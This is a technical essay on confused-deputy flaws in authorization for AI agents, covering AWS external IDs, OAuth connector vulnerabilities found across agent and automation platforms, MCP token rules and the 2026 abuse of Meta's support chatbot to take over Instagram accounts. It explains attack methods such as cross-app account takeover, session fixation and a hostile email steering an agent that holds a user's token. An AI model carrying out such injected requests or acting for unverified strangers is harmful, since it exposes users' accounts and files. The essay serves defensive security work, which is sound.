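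Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. In AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a customer hires Example Corp to monitor the customer's AWS account and help reduce its costs, as the company does for many other customers. AWS advises against giving such a company a long-term credential, so the customer instead creates a role, which is a set of permissions that someone else can use temporarily, and writes a trust policy that lists who may use it. The customer then tells Example Corp the role's name.

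Listing the trusted parties in a role's trust policy is often not enough, as NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains. In its example, a service accepts the name of a role, performs an operation with that role's permissions and returns the result. Bob and Carol both use the service, so both have roles that trust it. If Carol enters the name of Bob's role, AWS lets the service use that role because Bob's trust policy lists the service, and Carol receives Bob's data. A post on AWS Community suggests that someone in Carol's position could learn the name by deceiving people who know it.

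The service is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler. It has permission to use Bob's role on Bob's behalf, but Carol gets it to use the role for her just by supplying a name.

AWS's remedy is the external ID, an extra value that a trust policy can require. The service assigns each customer a different external ID and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. If Carol enters the name of Bob's role, the service sends her external ID, and AWS refuses the request because Bob's policy requires his. Bob's ID doesn't have to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help Carol as long as the service takes the ID from its own records rather than from her input.

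Close criticized access-control lists because a request identifies only its immediate sender. The external ID also identifies the customer the service is acting for. It serves a similar purpose to Tymshare's "hats" but works for any number of customers. AWS still relies on the service to send the right ID and can't detect when the service mixes up its customers.

A customer can also leave the optional external ID out of the policy. AWS therefore asks vendors to test each new customer's role by requesting it without the correct ID. If the request succeeds, the vendor should not store the role's name until the customer has corrected the policy.

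### Connectors supplied by strangers

The assistant that reads Maya's Gmail may offer connectors to hundreds of other services, and strangers may have supplied some of those connectors. This changes OAuth's usual assumption that the authorization server is trusted but the clients may not be. Ordinarily, a well-known company such as Google runs the server, and any developer can register an application as a client.

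In their 2025 study of platforms that connect many outside accounts, Luo and colleagues describe a "role reversal" in which the platform is now the client and the authorization servers belong to whoever contributed the connectors. The platform itself may be run by a company such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft. To add a connector, a developer registers the address of an authorization server and the address where the platform should exchange codes for tokens. Platforms usually vet connectors before listing them publicly, but a connector's servers run elsewhere, and their owner can change what they do after approval. Some platforms also let developers share connectors privately without any vetting.

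One OAuth client handles all these connectors. When Maya's browser comes back with an authorization code, the platform has to decide which connector's server should receive it, because the code does not identify its issuer. Platforms commonly keep track of the connector in either the state parameter, which OAuth clients use to match a reply to a request, or the return address to which the authorization server sends the browser. Luo and colleagues found that relying on either one alone leads to a flaw.

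A platform that relies on the state parameter is open to an attack called cross-app OAuth account takeover. The parameter shows which connector Maya chose at the start, but her browser may have passed through several authorization servers since then. A hostile connector can exploit this to receive a code that another service, such as Dropbox, issued for Maya's account. Dropbox will exchange the code only for the platform, which has to prove its identity. But the attacker also has an account on the platform and can get the platform to exchange the code there, which links Maya's Dropbox to the attacker's account. The platform is the confused deputy because it uses its own identity with Dropbox to act for someone who has no right to Maya's files.

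A platform that relies on the return address is vulnerable to cross-app OAuth request forgery. A hostile connector's server can change the address, so the platform may accept the attacker's code as a reply from Dropbox. Maya's platform account is then linked to the attacker's Dropbox, and anything the assistant saves for her goes there. The effect resembles login CSRF.

Both flaws occur because the platform never verifies that the connector where the linking began is the one that issued the code.

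### Testing eighteen platforms

Most of these platforms run closed software on their own servers, so outsiders can't inspect the code. Luo and colleagues built a tool, COVScan, that infers how a platform keeps track of connectors from whether an attempt to link an account succeeds. It needs only two ordinary connectors from the platform's marketplace, A and B, and works through up to three tests:

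1. The tool compares the return addresses for A and B. If they are identical, the platform must be relying on the state parameter, so it is open to account takeover.
2. If the addresses differ, the tool starts linking A but makes the reply arrive at B's address. If the linking still succeeds, the platform ignores the address and is open to account takeover.
3. If the linking fails, the platform may have noticed the mismatch, or it may have sent A's code to B's server, which rejected it. The tool tries again with a code from B. Success means that the platform relies on the address and is open to request forgery. Failure means that it has the necessary check.

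A person still has to navigate each platform's pages, and the tool could produce wrong results because it recognises failures by words such as "error" and "invalid". The researchers therefore also tried the attacks by hand, using their own test accounts and hostile connectors that they never put in a marketplace, and the results matched the tool's. Three platforms had fixed their flaws before the tool existed, so the researchers used it there only to confirm the fixes.

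Of 24 mainstream platforms, the researchers studied the 18 that accepted connectors from outside developers. Sixteen were vulnerable, 11 to account takeover and another five to request forgery. The vulnerable platforms were all eight virtual assistants, all four smart-home systems and four of the six workflow automation services, which chain together actions in different applications. On nine platforms, a victim only had to click a link, and the attacker did not have to get the hostile connector listed. Only Zapier and IFTTT, both workflow services, already had the check.

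The sample consists of prominent platforms with open marketplaces, so the proportion may not hold for connector platforms in general. But even established companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon had the flaw. Four popular open-source platforms also lacked the check, and at least one other product inherited the flaw by building on one of them.

The most serious case was in Microsoft's Power Automate. After one click by the victim, an attacker could get into their Outlook mail or read secrets stored in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The victim did not need a Power Automate account, only a current Microsoft login in the browser. Microsoft's services trusted Power Automate as another Microsoft product and did not prompt users for consent. The vulnerability scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft "ripped apart, rearchitected the whole connectors ecosystem" in response.

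### Comparing two records

Luo and colleagues propose giving each connector a unique identifier and putting it in both the state parameter and the return address. The state parameter then records which connector the platform contacted, and the return address records which connector issued the code, because an honest authorization server sends the browser only to the address registered for that connector. The platform compares the two identifiers before it sends the code anywhere, and stops if they differ.

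Only the platform can make this comparison, because Dropbox receives what looks like a normal request from a registered client and has no way to detect that the linking began with a different connector.

A similar existing OAuth defence lets each authorization server include its own identifier, called the issuer, in its reply. The issuer doesn't always identify the connector, because two connectors can share an issuer, such as an official Dropbox connector and a custom one with different permissions. Many platforms also have developers enter server addresses by hand and never obtain a reliable issuer for each server.

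A platform that already has separate addresses needs only to change its own code. One that has used a single address for everyone must persuade every connector's developer to register a new address, because switching immediately would break the connectors that had not changed. Some vendors added an extra consent screen in the meantime, which works only if users recognise and refuse a hostile connector. By November 2024, 11 of the 16 vendors had responded and nine had fixed the flaw, six with the full comparison and three with a consent screen.

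### User, tenant and connector

Many companies that build agents leave the linking process to a token broker, which keeps the tokens for all of them in one vault. The broker's customers are called tenants. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, show that each linked account must then stay tied to three things:

| Binding | What must hold | Flaw if it fails |
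|---|---|---|
| User | The person who finishes the linking is the one who started it | Cross-user session fixation |
| Tenant | Each tenant's connections stay separate from those of other tenants | Cross-tenant client ID confusion |
| Connector | The connector that completes the linking is the one where it began | Cross-tenant account takeover |

Researchers found 40 vendors vulnerable to cross-user session fixation, including makers of ordinary apps, integration platforms and AI agent infrastructure suppliers. Eight of the infrastructure suppliers, which handle OAuth for other companies, also had cross-tenant flaws.

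Session fixation can arise when a user links an account through a browser that is not logged in to the assistant. Suppose Maya is logged in to an assistant's phone app and wants to connect Dropbox. The app opens the phone's browser, and the vendor may put a session identifier in the web address to keep track of whose account to link. Once the linking is complete, the vendor stores the token under that identifier's user, even if someone else was using the browser. If an attacker starts the process and Maya opens the resulting link, the attacker's account gains access to her Dropbox. Dropbox may not ask for her consent if she has approved the assistant before.

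The vendor needs to verify that the same user started and finished the linking process. Websites have long dealt with an older form of session fixation by issuing a new session identifier when a user logs in, but that does not help here because the session already belongs to a logged-in user, the attacker.

To look for the flaw on a larger scale, the researchers wrote OASIS, a program that examines Android apps without running them. It searches for apps that display the names and logos of outside services together, then discards those that obtain tokens on the phone or just open another installed app. It then checks whether each remaining app itself processes the authorization server's reply. If not, OASIS infers that the vendor's server relies on the session identifier alone. Of 27 apps that the researchers confirmed had account linking, 23 were vulnerable. OASIS found 20 of these and raised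 no false alarms. The search covered only apps likely to link accounts in this way, so it gives no rate for Android apps overall.

None of the three bindings shows whether Maya wanted a particular action, so they do not protect her against injected instructions.

### Two repairs at Amazon

Luo and colleagues demonstrated two of these flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. Amazon has since fixed both.

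The user binding failed because AgentCore did not confirm that the person who finished linking an account was the one who had started. An attacker could start linking a Dropbox account, for example, through a company's agent, and a victim who opened the link would complete the process for the attacker. Amazon's fix, now described in its developer guide, sends the browser back to the company's own application, where the user has a login session. The person who finished can then be compared with the person who started. Part of this check depends on the company's application because the vault has no record of who is logged in to the application.

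The connector binding failed because the vault used a single return address for all tenants' connectors, so a hostile tenant could add its own connector and receive codes meant for another tenant's connector. Amazon added a unique identifier to each connector's address and now requires the address to match throughout the process.

In the 2025 study, the attacker needed a platform with an open marketplace. A shared vault removes that requirement. A company might allow only connectors that its own staff have written, but it cannot control what other tenants add to the same vault.

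The problem resembles the one AWS solved with external IDs. In both cases, a company acts for many customers under one identity, so a request or reply needs an extra value to show which customer or connector it concerns. AWS had offered external IDs to monitoring companies since at least 2019, but AgentCore's vault initially had no equivalent for its connectors.

### What state and PKCE verify

OAuth has two protections against attackers who interfere with linking, and developers might reasonably expect them to prevent these flaws. One is the state parameter, which works like a CSRF form token, except that the platform checks for it in the authorization server's reply.

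In the connector flaws, the state value comes back intact, so the check succeeds. The check proves that the reply belongs to a process that began in Maya's browser, but not that the expected connector issued the code. Luo and colleagues report that a leading language-model platform originally had no state parameter. Its engineers added one after the researchers' first report, but the platform remained open to cross-app request forgery until the researchers contacted it again.

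Session fixation also gets past the state check. The link puts the attacker's OAuth session in Maya's browser, so the state value matches. Most developers described in the 2026 study had implemented the state check correctly but had not tied the OAuth session to the user's login on the original app or website.

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) ties the request for a code to the later exchange of that code for a token. The client chooses a random secret *v* and sends *c* = *H*(*v*) with the authorization request, where *H* is a function easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When the client exchanges the code, it reveals *v*, and the authorization server checks that *H*(*v*) = *c*. A thief who has the code but not *v* can't exchange it.

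This equation does not identify the platform user who will receive the token. In session fixation, the platform itself creates *v* and *c* for a single linking process and later exchanges the code, so the equation holds even though the attacker started the process and Maya finished it. In an account takeover, a hostile connector can make Maya's request carry the *c* from the attacker's attempt, and the platform then supplies the matching *v*. Three of the platforms in the 2025 study supported PKCE, but it did not stop either connector flaw.

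Separate return addresses do not help by themselves either. Five of the 11 platforms vulnerable to account takeover used them but never checked that the address matched the connector the user chose.

### The IETF's draft guidance

The IETF, which develops internet standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* in January 2025. An addition now in preparation, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), sets out new requirements for clients that connect to many services. Two of its co-authors, Luo and Fung, also worked on both studies of account linking.

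To keep connectors apart, the draft requires the client to build an identifier for each connection context that includes the connector and, where necessary, the tenant and the authorization server's configuration. The client must put the identifier in the return address, store it in the user's session, compare the two when the reply arrives and stop if they differ. The client can use the issuer instead of this identifier only under several conditions. One is that the client uses the issuer to look up the server's addresses when it needs them, because filling in a form once from the issuer's published details would leave the flaw in place.

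To prevent session fixation, the draft requires that the same user start and complete the linking process. The client must verify this before it exchanges the code. If the reply arrives somewhere the user has no login session, the client can ask the user to log in again or send the browser back to the app or website where the session exists. An attacker must not be able to control that destination.

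The draft also covers brokers that register only once with a service such as Google and use the same registration for every tenant. Google then sees one client. If Maya has approved one company's agent, Google may silently approve another company's agent through the same broker, even a hostile one. This looks closely related to the client ID confusion in the 2026 study. The draft offers two remedies:

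- **Separate registrations:** each tenant registers with Google under its own identifier, so Google can ask Maya about each one. This takes considerable work when a broker supports many services.
- **A consent screen at the broker:** the broker names the tenant and asks Maya before it contacts Google. This avoids the extra registrations, but Maya may have to approve two screens.

Neither remedy requires a change at Google, so brokers can adopt them without waiting for every outside service to change. The separate registrations work somewhat like external IDs, since they let Google distinguish between the companies the broker is acting for.

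The draft also covers clients that prove their identity with a signed statement instead of a shared secret. A hostile authorization server may get a client to address this statement to an honest server, then use it there to impersonate the client. To prevent this, the draft prefers that the client name only the intended server's verified issuer as the statement's audience, the party that should accept it.

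The guidance has changed as the working group has discussed it. In December 2025, Würtele and colleagues wrote that account takeover required some connections to share a return address. The July 2026 version drops this condition and warns that separate addresses are not enough unless the client also compares them. There is related disagreement over OAuth 2.1, a planned revision of the main standard. According to the IETF's *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes* (2026), Luo objected in March that requiring the issuer in replies would not be enough, and another participant agreed that developers needed more guidance.

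In a message to the working group, Luo described a rough consensus that the new document should accompany the 2025 guidance instead of replacing it. The group adopted the draft in late 2025. As of July 2026, Würtele and colleagues' draft was still a working-group document and had not gone to the IESG for approval. Its current version expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

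## MCP servers and tokens made out to the wrong service

A platform with a marketplace can review a connector before listing it. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data, also lets an assistant use a service that the assistant's vendor has never dealt with. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month.

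An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as file search, to any compatible assistant. An MCP client is the part of the assistant that connects to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) maps these roles onto OAuth. The assistant is the OAuth client, the MCP server accepts tokens, as Gmail does, and an authorization server issues them. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules are meant for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine as a process should take its credentials from its environment.

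Suppose Maya asks her assistant for a board presentation from her company's file store, which the assistant has never used. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a request of this kind:

1. The assistant asks the file store for the document without a token. The file store refuses, and its reply points to a page that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The assistant reads that page and then fetches the authorization server's own description, which gives the addresses for obtaining consent and tokens.
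3. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server.
4. Maya logs in and consents in her browser, and the assistant exchanges the resulting code for a token, with PKCE protecting the exchange.
5. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached.

When Maya linked Gmail, the vendor had already registered its assistant with Google. An MCP client often isn't registered in advance. With Dynamic Client Registration, it sends its details to the authorization server and gets an identifier back without anyone approving the request. With the newer Client ID Metadata Documents, the identifier is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the client. Dissanayaka stresses that this identifies the client but doesn't make it trustworthy, so the authorization server still has to decide whether to deal with it.

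### A proxy server with one identity for everyone

Some MCP servers are proxies, which connect assistants to another company's service. A proxy for a calendar service, for example, accepts OAuth tokens from assistants and is also an OAuth client of the calendar service. If the calendar service doesn't let clients register themselves, the proxy uses the same fixed identifier there for every assistant's requests.

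The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a confused deputy that can arise when four conditions hold together:

- The proxy uses a single client identifier with the outside service's authorization server.
- Assistants can register themselves with the proxy, and each gets its own identifier.
- After the user first consents, the outside authorization server leaves a cookie in the browser and doesn't ask again.
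- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each assistant before sending the browser to the outside service.

Suppose Maya has already connected her assistant to her calendar through the proxy. An attacker registers another client with the proxy and gets Maya to open a link that starts connecting that client to her calendar. The calendar service finds the cookie from her earlier consent to the proxy and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the return address that the attacker registered, and the attacker can exchange the code for access to Maya's calendar.

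In Gallo's terms, the attacker's client is the party without the privilege, and the proxy is the deputy. The calendar service has an accurate record that Maya approved the proxy, but no record of which assistant she approved it for. Asking for her approval every time would not fully solve the problem, because the calendar service's approval screen would show the name of the proxy, which she already trusts.

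The proxy therefore has to ask each user to approve each client. It must keep a list of these approvals and check it before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions and the return address. The documentation also describes several mistakes a developer could make with this page. A cookie that records that the user has consented, but not to which client, recreates the flaw inside the proxy. Setting the state cookie before Maya approves also recreates it, because an attacker can then craft a request that bypasses the page. The proxy must also compare return addresses exactly, without wildcards, and protect the page against CSRF.

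This is essentially the consent screen that Würtele and colleagues propose for token brokers. It works only if Maya notices an unfamiliar client. Clients supply their own names, so the return address on the page may be more useful to her than the name.

MCP now discourages Dynamic Client Registration, but the flaw remains in proxies that still support it. Metadata documents also let unknown clients identify themselves, so a proxy that accepts these documents and uses one identifier for all clients would presumably need the same consent page.

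### The ban on token passthrough

The developer of a proxy could avoid a separate linking process by forwarding whatever token the assistant sends. MCP's documentation calls this token passthrough and forbids it. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it. To call another service, it must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server.

If an MCP server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay. The token may never be verified, because the MCP server and the outside service each rely on the other to do it. Rate limits and monitoring can also fail if they depend on knowing which service a token is for. The outside service's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong source, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart.

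The ban on forwarding tokens is consistent with the Tymshare case, where the compiler should have used the customer's authority for the debugging file instead of its own. In Hardy's reworked example, the customer hands over a capability for a single file. Forwarding Maya's token would also use her authority, but an ordinary access token covers everything in its scope, and whoever receives it can present it to any service that accepts it.

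The drawback of obeying the ban is that the proxy has to hold its own tokens for all its users' calendars and choose the right one for each request. This puts it in the same position as the deputies in the earlier cases and makes the consent check for each client more important.

### A valid token at the wrong service

Suppose Maya's company uses one authorization server for two MCP servers, the file store and a note-taking service that another firm runs. Maya connects her assistant to the note-taking service, and the assistant sends it a token with every request. If the service is hostile, or someone has broken into it, it can present the same token to the file store. Whether the file store should accept it depends on whom the token was issued for:

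| Check at the file store | Token with no audience | Token issued for the note-taking service |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted authorization server issued it | Passes | Passes |
| It has not expired | Passes | Passes |
| It belongs to a user who may read the files | Passes | Passes |
| The file store is its audience | Nothing to compare | Fails |

If the file store makes only the first three checks, it hands Maya's documents to the note-taking service. A narrow scope might prevent this, but not if both services use a general scope such as "read".

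The fix is to name the intended service in the token. Let aud(*t*) be the set of services that should accept a token *t*. Before accepting *t*, a service *s* must check that *s* ∈ aud(*t*), in addition to making the usual checks. Here aud(*t*) contains only the note-taking service, so the file store rejects the token.

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) defines how a client tells the authorization server which service to name in a token. MCP requires the assistant to put the MCP server's address in a "resource" parameter, both when it sends Maya to give consent and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server limits the token to that address, and the MCP server checks the limit on every request.

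All three programs must support the binding. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that it works only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter regardless, partly to prepare for wider support. If the authorization server ignores the parameter and issues a token with no audience, the file store must reject the token unless it can confirm another way that the token was meant for it. Maya's connection may then fail, which is inconvenient but safe. A file store that accepts the token without confirming this remains exposed to tokens meant for other services.

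The assistant can't reliably tell which of these has happened. The IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) points out that a client has no practical standard way to confirm that a token is valid for the service it asked for. The draft proposes that the authorization server name the service in its reply.

The note-taking service in this example has stolen the token, and audience binding restricts where a stolen token works. Audience binding doesn't help if a thief steals a token issued for the file store, or if the assistant itself uses that token on behalf of the wrong party.

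### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Until June 2025, MCP's authorization rules made the MCP server responsible for logging users in and for issuing and accepting tokens. The revision of 18 June separated these jobs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), it classed MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens, and had them publish where their authorization server is. It also required clients to use the "resource" parameter, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at the login company Okta, welcomed the change as a way to fit MCP to companies' existing OAuth systems.

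The protocol's revision of 25 November 2025 made metadata documents a recommended way for clients to identify themselves (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Dynamic Client Registration stayed as an option, largely for older systems. The revision also let a server ask for further scopes when an operation needs them, so an assistant could begin with permission to read and request permission to write later. Model Context Protocol (2025) barred clients from proceeding if the authorization server didn't advertise support for PKCE.

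The revision of 28 July 2026 tightened the connection between a client and its authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

- **Issuer check:** the client records which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser. If the reply names an issuer, the client must compare the two before it sends the code anywhere.
- **Separate credentials:** a client must store its credentials under the issuer that provided them and must not use them with another authorization server.
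- **Application type:** a client that registers dynamically must declare what kind of application it is, so the authorization server can apply the right rules to its return address.
- **Registration:** Dynamic Client Registration is now deprecated, which means that new systems should avoid it, though it will remain available for at least twelve months.

The issuer check addresses a problem like the one on the connector platforms, where a code from one service could end up at another's server. The check is still incomplete because MCP only recommends that authorization servers include their issuer identifier in their replies, and the client proceeds if a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will. The project expects to require the identifier in a future revision. Luo's objection to relying on the issuer also applies to some extent, since Maya's file store and note-taking service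 share an issuer and the check can't distinguish them. MCP relies on the token's audience to do that.

The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to store something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The documentation forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity and advises them to tie each handle to the user named in the token. With Close's unguessable addresses, by contrast, knowing the address is enough to gain access. The stricter rule suits agents because the model writes the tool arguments, so the handle is part of the text it processes.

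Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization and notes that none is a fundamentally new concept. They apply established OAuth practice to a setting with many more clients and servers. That is probably a good reason to trust them, but it also means they rely on OAuth's assumption that a client with valid permission is doing what its user wants.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

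In the flow so far, Maya approves each server herself. Companies found this awkward because employees had to connect each service separately and security staff couldn't apply a common policy. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to the employer's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins.

It uses a signed document with the long name Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF draft, specify the exchange. For Maya's assistant and the file store, it would go like this:

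1. Maya signs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and names the authorization server it wants to approach. It can also name the file store and the scopes it needs.
3. The identity provider checks that the ID token was meant for this assistant and applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on Maya's role or group. If the policy allows the access, the provider returns an ID-JAG that identifies Maya, the assistant and the authorization server that should accept it.
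4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the file store's authorization server and proves its own identity. The server checks that the document names it as the only audience and names the same assistant as the client.
5. The authorization server applies its own policy, which may narrow or refuse the access, and issues an access token. The assistant uses this token at the file store as usual.

Maya sees one login and no consent screen for the file store. The audience check now protects the approval as well as the token, since an ID-JAG made out to one authorization server can't be used at another. An additional service in the chain would need a new ID-JAG.

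The exchange also removes some of the conditions for the proxy flaw. The assistant obtains its token directly, without sending Maya's browser to the file store's authorization server, so there is no remembered consent there for an attacker to exploit. The draft advises against using the method with clients that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop applications, and recommends ordinary consent for them instead. An MCP server that acts as a proxy and connects to an outside service under a shared identity still needs to keep its clients separate when it makes that connection.

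#### Central control and revocation

The Model Context Protocol project's announcement lists the benefits. An administrator enables a server once, employees get access according to their roles, and the company has a single record of these decisions. Employees are also less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, because they no longer choose an account for each server.

Removing access should be easier as well. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation at the identity provider as taking effect immediately across all MCP clients. This seems too strong if it includes tokens that assistants already hold. In the draft by Parecki and colleagues, the file store trusts its own authorization server and has no direct relationship with the identity provider. The draft's examples, which don't set required values, show an ID-JAG that expires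 after five minutes and an access token that lasts 24 hours. If Maya left the company, the identity provider could refuse new grants at once, but an existing token might keep working until it expired or its issuer revoked it. A company that needs faster revocation should ask each service how long its tokens last.

Adoption is still partial. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and early servers included Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, notes that both the client and the server need an existing sign-on relationship with the customer's identity provider. A server without one has to use the ordinary flow.

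#### An administrator's approval instead of the user's

The consent screen was also how Maya learned what her assistant could reach. McGuinness acknowledges in *ID-JAG Beyond the Enterprise IdP* that users may lose this visibility if the company's controls are weak or opaque. But he does not think ID-JAG gives the identity provider new power. A provider that can log Maya in to the file store could already sign in as her and click through the consent screen, so ID-JAG makes existing trust explicit and easier to review.

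McGuinness, who helped write the draft, makes a sound argument about dishonest identity providers, but it applies less to what honest ones do every day. An administrator who enables twelve servers for a department may connect them all to the assistant of someone who would have chosen only two. If Maya's assistant then reads a hostile email, the email can influence a program with access to all twelve. Role-based limits help, but Maya's role usually permits far more than she has asked the assistant to do today.

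A company has good reasons to accept this. The files belong to the employer, and an administrator may judge a server's reliability better than an employee who clicks through a dozen similar screens. The screens were never a strong check on individual actions either, since Maya saw each one only when she connected a service. But the token now represents her employer's consent to the assistant's requests instead of her own, even though the file store still receives those requests in her name.

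### Whose text caused the call

Now suppose that every program follows the rules. Maya's assistant has a token for the file store that names her, was issued to the right client and has the right audience. The assistant reads a stranger's email asking for the board presentation and requests the file. The request passes every check because the user, client and audience are the same as they would be if Maya had asked for the file.

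OAuth records consent when Maya or her employer grants access, and the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth can show that the permission behind such a call is valid, but "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." ShadowLeak, an attack on an agent that read mail with its user's token, exploited this gap.

Asking for extra permission gives Maya another chance, though a limited one, to notice a problem. When the assistant attempts something outside its scope, the MCP server can refuse and list the scopes it requires, and the assistant should then normally ask for them. A stranger's email could trigger this request as easily as Maya could. She may see a screen asking for permission to write files without seeing the text that led the assistant to request it. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the identity provider may approve the wider access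 by policy without showing her a screen.

InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* reports that the extension determines whether a user may connect a client to a server, and with what scope, but does not authorize the individual actions that follow. Companies need separate controls for those.

How to identify the agent is also partly unsettled. An ID-JAG has an optional field for an actor who works on the user's behalf, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for filling it in to future specifications. They also warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's, because one application may run many agents. The case of Meta's support assistant later raised the practical question of whether a service should weigh the agent's authority separately from the user's. A completed actor field would show which agent sent the request to the file store,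 but not that a stranger's email had prompted it.

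## Meta's support assistant and the question of whose authority an agent uses

Maya's assistant uses permissions that she or her employer granted. Other agents use the authority of the company that runs them. Meta's AI support assistant was one of these, and in the spring of 2026 strangers used it to take over Instagram accounts.

Meta (2026) launched the assistant worldwide in March and promised it would carry out requests as well as answer questions. It could report scams, change privacy and profile settings, and reset passwords. These actions came to Facebook first, with Instagram to follow, but Meta had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who were locked out of Facebook or Instagram. A Reuters report, reprinted by Inside Retail as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, explains that users who lost their accounts had long had trouble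 reaching a human.

### The missing email check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the flaw. Someone locked out of an Instagram account could ask the recovery tool to email them a password reset link. The tool should have refused if their email address differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it sent the link anyway, and whoever received it could choose a new password. That person could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a texted code.

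The attack probably did not work against accounts with two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers said their method failed against such accounts, which agrees with Meta's letter. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports instead that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication entirely.

### Dates, numbers and Meta's response

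The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) say the breach occurred on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The Decoder, citing a security blog, traces the method on Telegram back to late March, so the takeovers may have started before 17 April. Instructions spread more widely at the end of May. Hackers then posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's dormant account and a senior US Space Force official's account. They also took short usernames, which can sell for large sums.

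Meta reported in its Maine filing that 20,225 people were affected. In its Nebraska letter, which concerns 37 of them, Meta explains how it counted. It included users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no second factor, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of those resets may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same reasoning to the total. Some coverage instead treated the figure as a minimum, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which gives it as "at least" 20,225.

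Meta said in its letter that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled all the reset links the faulty code had produced. It made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again and told them to choose new passwords. Meta planned to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other services.

The date of the fix is less clear. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before the discovery date in Meta's filings. A Meta spokesperson said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites reports that more accounts were lost the next day. Some of those losses may have involved a second method circulating at the time.

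### Meta's authority over every account

Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls the assistant a confused deputy, and few modern cases are as close to Hardy's original. Tymshare's compiler could write to the billing file because its licence covered the whole directory, and Meta's recovery system could reset any account's password because any user might get locked out. Both deputies held the operator's authority over everyone's property and used it on a target that the requester had merely named, the customer by typing a filename and the attacker by typing a username.

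Tymshare's repair let the compiler "switch hats" and open the debugging file with the customer's own authority. That would not have worked at Meta, because someone who has lost access to an account has no working authority over it for the recovery system to use. The system has to use Meta's authority, so it must first establish that the requester owns the account.

Capabilities don't remove this step either. A password reset link is much like a capability, since it designates one account and lets whoever holds the link take control of it. Meta's system issued a valid link and sent it to the wrong person. The usual safeguard is to send the link only to an address the owner has already registered, so that a stranger who requests a link doesn't receive it.

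In its letter, Meta insists that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a separate code path". Hardy said something similar about his compiler, whose output code was correct when the programmers wrote it. But this defence depends on what counts as the tool. The assistant and the other software together were the deputy, since the assistant accepted an address from a stranger, the other software acted on it, and neither checked that it belonged to the owner.

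### Authentication failure or prompt injection

Commentators disagreed about whether the attack was prompt injection. Willison (2026) writes in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that it "hardly even qualifies" as one, and concludes that a support bot shouldn't be able to take someone through account recovery in one step. The Decoder considers it a prompt injection at its core, because a language model can't reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one.

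Willison has the better case. If the recovery system had used an ordinary web form instead of a chatbot, and the form had passed the new address to the same faulty code, the attacker would have received the same link. The attackers were the assistant's users and asked for a service it offered, so they did not have to hide instructions in material it was reading for someone else. A stricter model might have refused some of them, but an honest owner who had lost access to an old mailbox could have made an almost identical request.

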